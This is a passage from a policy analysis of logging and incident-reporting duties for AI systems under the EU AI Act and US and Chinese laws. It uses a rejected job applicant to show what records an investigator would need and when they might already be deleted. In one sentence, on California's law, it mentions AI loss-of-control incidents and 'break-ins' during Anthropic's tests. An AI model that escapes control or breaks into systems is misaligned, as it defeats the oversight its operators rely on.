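2. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the deployer each keep the logs they control for at least six months.
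3. Under Article 21, the provider gives an authority access to its logs when the authority makes a reasoned request.
4. Under Article 73, the provider reports any serious incident, usually within 15 days, and investigates it.

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives the logs three purposes: helping to identify situations in which the system may become dangerous or change substantially, supporting monitoring by the provider, and supporting monitoring by the deployer. It does not list the data that would serve these purposes. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* advises providers to decide what to log from their own risk assessment. For each risk, they should check whether existing logs would capture the events that lead to it and, if not, weigh the cost of logging more. Under this approach, the logs have no dedicated field for a risk that the provider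 did not foresee.

Only remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance from camera footage, has a minimum list of what logs must contain. The log must give the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. It therefore preserves the image when the software wrongly matches a passer-by, but if the software misses the person the police are looking for, the minimum log shows only when the software was in use and which database it searched.

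Article 12 of the AI Act covers what a system must be able to record. The American rule for airliners requires the recorder to run from take-off to landing, but the Act does not require as directly that logging stay on. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, which could include keeping logging on.

The duty to keep logs covers only those under the firm's control. Suppose a recruitment product sends each CV to a language model that another company runs. That company may hold the only record of the model's inputs and outputs. The Act requires the two firms to agree in writing on what information and technical access the recruitment product's provider needs, so whether an investigator can obtain that record may depend on a contract signed years earlier.

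The reporting deadlines in *Article 73* run from the day the provider, or in some cases the deployer, learns of the incident. The limit is 15 days for most serious incidents, 10 if someone has died, and 2 for a widespread breach or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before telling the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. This helps because a repair can destroy evidence of a fault, but the rule covers changes to the system and does not expressly stop firms from deleting the logs on schedule.

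### When the duties start

The logging duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices. Lawmakers blamed the delay on late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

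The regulation sets no new date for Article 73, which has technically applied since August 2026. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the regulation postponed the provisions that define that category, so there is probably nothing to report under it yet.

A provider that sells one copy of a system in the EU before the start date can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. An employer could buy such a product in 2029 and have no duty under the Act to keep its logs. Recruitment software changes often, so the length of this exemption will depend largely on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

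ISO/IEC 24970, the technical standard that should fill in the details, is close to completion. *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, from Serbia's standards institute, ISS, records that voting on the draft closed on 11 February 2026. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards institute, DIN, lists a final draft for Europe.

The draft standard is more specific than the Act about what to log. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, the draft covers error messages and their severity, failed operations, retries, handovers to a person, times and, where privacy permits, user identities. It includes a sample data structure but does not require a particular one. Two suppliers could both follow the standard and still produce logs that no single tool can read, as already happens with infusion pumps.

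### California, New York and China

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it mainly requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Logging starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | Logs, technical documentation and incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety documents and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Safety documents and incident reports |
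| China's Cybersecurity Law | In force since 2017 | Network logs, kept for at least six months |

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or less if lives are in imminent danger. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a report must give the nature and date of the incident. Under the statute, which Counsel Stack reprints, it must also state whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. These details are enough to alert officials but not to reconstruct the incident. One category of incident is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, so the break-ins during Anthropic's tests would not have counted in that category.

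Outsiders will see little of what the state receives. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, and that companies may remove trade secrets from the versions legislators see. From 2027, the state's emergency services office will publish a summary.

New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* reports that the law also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office could build the expertise that NHTSA lacked in the General Motors case by dealing repeatedly with the same few developers, but the law gives it reports rather than logs to work from.

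China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators, a category broad enough to include online AI services, to record how their networks run and any security events. Since September 2025, rules on labelling AI-generated content have also required providers to keep logs for at least six months when they give a user content without a visible label. These records can help trace a user or an attack, but neither the law nor the labelling rules require the data that would explain a model's decision.

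### A rejected applicant

Suppose an employer in the EU uses recruitment software covered by the AI Act. On 10 January 2028 the software scores an applicant 58 out of 100, below the cut-off of 60, and the employer rejects her. She later hears that several people who, like her, had taken time off to care for relatives had the same experience, and she complains on 10 October. Unless another law required them to keep their logs for longer, the employer and the software provider could have deleted them in July.

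To learn why she failed, an investigator would want at least the following.

| Record | What it could show | Does Article 12 name it? | Would it exist after nine months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her CV as the software read it | Whether the software misread or dropped something | No | Perhaps, in the employer's own files |
| Software and model version | Which version to test | No | Perhaps, in the provider's release history |
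| The employer's criteria and cut-off | Whether the employer's own settings excluded her | No | Perhaps |
| Her score and any reasons given | How close she came and what counted against her | No | Only if a firm chose to keep it |
| The reviewer's name and actions | Whether a person made a real decision | Only for remote biometric identification | Only if a firm chose to keep it |
| Other applicants' data and scores | Whether the software treated similar people differently | No | Only if a firm chose to keep it |
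| Technical documentation | How the provider designed and tested the software | No, but Article 11 requires it | Yes, for ten years |

With the CV, the software version and the settings, the investigator could rerun the software with the career gap removed. If the score rose to 64, the gap was probably the reason she didn't get an interview. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the investigator would need to run both versions of the CV many times and compare the average scores. If the provider had since updated the software and kept no copy of the old version, the investigator could only test a different system from the one that assessed her.

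A log may still contain items marked "No" in the third column. A regulator could reasonably argue that nobody can monitor a scoring system without its inputs, outputs and version, and many engineers want this data anyway. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed one logging tool both to fix errors and to meet Article 12. The tool could trace individual model calls, but it identified users only by organisation. Recording individual reviewers would have meant changing how people logged in, and the company foresaw a possible conflict with privacy.

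Six months is also a minimum. The Act requires logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and a court might decide that recruitment logs must last as long as applicants have to sue. But data protection law discourages keeping personal data longer than necessary. An employer can point to a simple rule when it deletes logs at six months, but has to justify keeping CVs for three years.

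The applicant herself has one right, which is to ask the employer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the software's role and the main elements of the decision (*Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision). The provision does not make this right depend on the log still existing. By October, though, an honest employer might be able to describe how the software generally works but not what it did with her CV.

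She cannot demand the log under Article 21, which gives access only to authorities. If she goes to an equality body, the amended Act has that body ask the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for AI systems) for the records, and the authority must obtain them from the provider or employer if necessary. By the time this process began, the provider and employer could lawfully have deleted the logs.

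### What a complete log can leave out

A different objection is that the usual logs leave out the people involved. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, times and errors are not enough for compliance when humans and AI systems share the work. It proposes also recording who had authority at each point, the system's intended and actual roles, when a person checked the result, how anyone corrected a mistake, and who was responsible for the final decision.

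This might matter in recruitment, for example. An employer may describe its software as advisory while its recruiters reject every applicant who scores below 60 without opening a CV. An ordinary log would contain the score and the rejection, but a record of how long the recruiter had the CV open, or whether anyone ever overruled the software, would reveal that the score was deciding the outcome. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that keeping a log and ensuring human oversight are separate duties under the Act, so a firm can fulfil one without fulfilling the other.

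There is little evidence for the proposed schema. It comes with two examples, an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice on bereavement fares. The customer had kept a screenshot of the advice, so the tribunal could decide without a better log. Neither example tests whether investigators reach the right answer more often with the extra fields.

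*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) identifies another gap: when several AI agents share a decision, no single log records all of it. One agent might summarise the CV, a second check the applicant's qualifications and a third rank the candidates. If the first agent leaves out a degree, the third agent's log will show a correct ranking based on an incomplete summary. The paper suggests a common protocol for tracing work between agents but does not yet specify it formally.

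Others worry more about whether a log can be trusted than about what it contains. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission forum, argues that because disputes will usually concern the operator's conduct, a log that only the operator can vouch for proves little. Its author, who promotes an open tool for this purpose, proposes that the system sign and number every entry. Anyone could then check the signatures with independently written software, and a skipped number would reveal a missing entry.

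Numbering the entries would have helped in Bridgend, where nobody could tell whether missing blood sugar readings had ever existed. However, an operator that controls both the log and the signing key could leave out an action, number the rest in an unbroken sequence and sign them all. Sending each signature to an outsider as it is made would stop the operator from rewriting entries later, but not from making a false entry in the first place.

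### The case for flexible rules

Article 12 covers systems as different as exam marking, border control and credit scoring, and a single list of fields would suit few of them. Fixed lists also go out of date, and the list for flight recorders had no item for MCAS. For similar reasons, the 2026 regulation dropped a binding template for providers' monitoring plans in favour of guidance with a voluntary template, so that each company can fit the plan to its own organisation.

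Vehicle recorders show the danger of giving manufacturers too much freedom. American carmakers may leave out accelerator pedal readings, which could have helped to settle the Bookout case. The AI Act already contains a workable compromise for biometric systems, which have a short list of minimum log contents in addition to the general logging purposes. Flexibility is a good reason not to write one list for every system, but it does not explain why recruitment systems have none.

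Storage costs are unlikely to be the main obstacle. If each applicant's log took 200 kilobytes, software that screened a million people a year would produce 200 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. Building the logging system, controlling access and paying someone to read the logs cost more. The IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot show that the policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

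Privacy is the stronger objection, because a useful recruitment log holds the career history of everyone the employer turned down. A log that would expose unfair treatment of these applicants could also harm them if it leaked. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, recommends logging only what the Act's three purposes need and replacing names with codes where possible, but codes would protect CVs little better than they protect chats.

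### What the earlier cases predict

The earlier cases point to seven conditions that made records usable. The predictions below assume that the Act takes effect as it stands and that the final logging standard resembles the draft.

| Condition | Prediction for the Act's logs | Confidence | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified fields | Suppliers' logs will differ, and many will omit how a person used the result. | High | An AI log can hold all the text a model read and wrote, far more than a car's crash recorder saves. |
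| Integrity | More disputes will turn on missing entries than on forged ones. | Medium | An AI log may pass through several companies, while a pump's starts in one device. |
| Outside access | Authorities will usually get the logs that still exist, but applicants and researchers rarely will. | Medium | Air crash investigators hold the recorder itself. An AI authority will often receive a copy. |
| Standing investigator | Most explanations will come from providers' own inquiries. | Medium | A plane crash forces an inquiry, but an unfair rejection may go unnoticed. |
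| Documentation | Authorities will understand these logs better than hospitals understood their pumps' logs. | Medium | Design documents explain a pump's error code. They may not explain why a trained model preferred one CV. |
| Exposure data | The public will not be able to calculate error rates. | High | A recruitment log could include every applicant, so the firm may already hold the total that crash reports lack. |
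| Enough retention | Many recruitment logs will be gone before anyone complains. | High | After a visible accident, someone is likely to ask for the log within days. |

The prediction about investigators is the most likely to change. The Act has no equivalent of the independent agencies that investigate air crashes, and under Article 73 the provider of the suspect system investigates first. But the 2026 regulation gave the Commission's AI Office powers over some systems, including those built by the same company as the underlying general-purpose model. The office can enter premises, copy records, and order a company to explain its system and retain data. A company that resists can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

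An order to retain data could solve the problem of logs being deleted after six months, if the AI Office issues it in time. Most employers buying recruitment software from a smaller supplier would fall under a national authority instead, and the slow creation of these authorities is one reason for the delay. The AI Office must also publish its decisions on fines and binding commitments. The public will learn from these which rule a company broke, but the office does not have to publish a full account of the cause like the one Indonesia's investigators published on the Lion Air crash.

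AI systems could provide better exposure data than cars do. Researchers had to obtain Waymo's mileage separately from its crash reports. A recruitment provider could count selections and rejections in one file and compare groups, as New York's audits do. But a lower selection rate for applicants with a career gap would not show whether the difference was justified, because nobody learns how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

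The Act requires providers to collect and analyse performance data, but not to publish figures like these. The amended law lets firms process data on ethnicity, health and other sensitive traits, under strict conditions, when they need it to find and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A company that fixes its software promptly would have to discard the data an outsider could use to work out how many people the old version had treated unfairly.
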